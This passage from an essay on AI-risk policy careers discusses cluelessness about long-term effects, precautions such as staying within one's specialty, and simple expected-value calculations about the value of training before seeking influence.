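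People who work on extinction risk reply that the long-term effects of their work are easier to judge than most. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it has a large and lasting effect, which is good provided that humanity's future is likely to be good. A charity that saves children from malaria also changes population, incomes and politics for generations, and nobody knows whether those effects are good on balance. Donating to such a charity instead of taking a policy job therefore doesn't avoid cluelessness about long-term effects.

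The reply supports the goal of preventing extinction better than it supports particular policies for doing so. An official can know that extinction would be terrible without knowing whether a particular export rule makes it more or less likely. Counting only people alive today removes most of the worry about distant centuries, but it doesn't resolve this uncertainty about the rule. Cluelessness is a better reason to prefer measures that fairly clearly reduce the risk, such as securing a dangerous model against theft, than to avoid policy work altogether.

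### Precautions and what they cost

80,000 Hours advises people in government to rule out, where they can, anything that might do serious harm. It also advises them to get training, draw on the field's experience, and take on only as much influence as their abilities justify.

People can increase their impact by ruling out their riskiest actions. Suppose an official is right about 75% of decisions within their specialty and 45% of decisions outside it, and makes half of their changes in each group. They are right 60% of the time overall, which gives the 165 expected lives saved calculated earlier. If they leave decisions outside their specialty alone, they make half as many changes but save 206 lives in expectation. This works only if they know the limits of their competence. An official who avoids every controversial decision will also avoid many they would have gotten right.

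Neutral selection also has a drawback. Moore told Bordelon that TechCongress takes no corporate money and sees it as a "red flag" when an applicant wants to work only on AI. That should reduce conflicts of interest. But fellows without a particular concern about AI are less likely to use their posts to reduce catastrophic risk, so the counterfactual share, *c*, is probably smaller.

Consulting others before acting usually takes a few phone calls. The downside is greater when the others share a blind spot or have an interest in silence, as colleagues at an AI company might when an employee wants to report a danger. Under Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's principle, people may act alone in such cases, but should first set a higher standard of evidence.

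Whether training is worth the delay depends on how much time is left to influence policy. Suppose chances to change policy come once every five years on average, and an official who is right 60% of the time could spend two years learning before trying to influence anything. Over an eight-year career, the delay is worthwhile if it raises the official's accuracy to just over 61%. If the important decisions will all come within three years, training would have to raise it to 75%.
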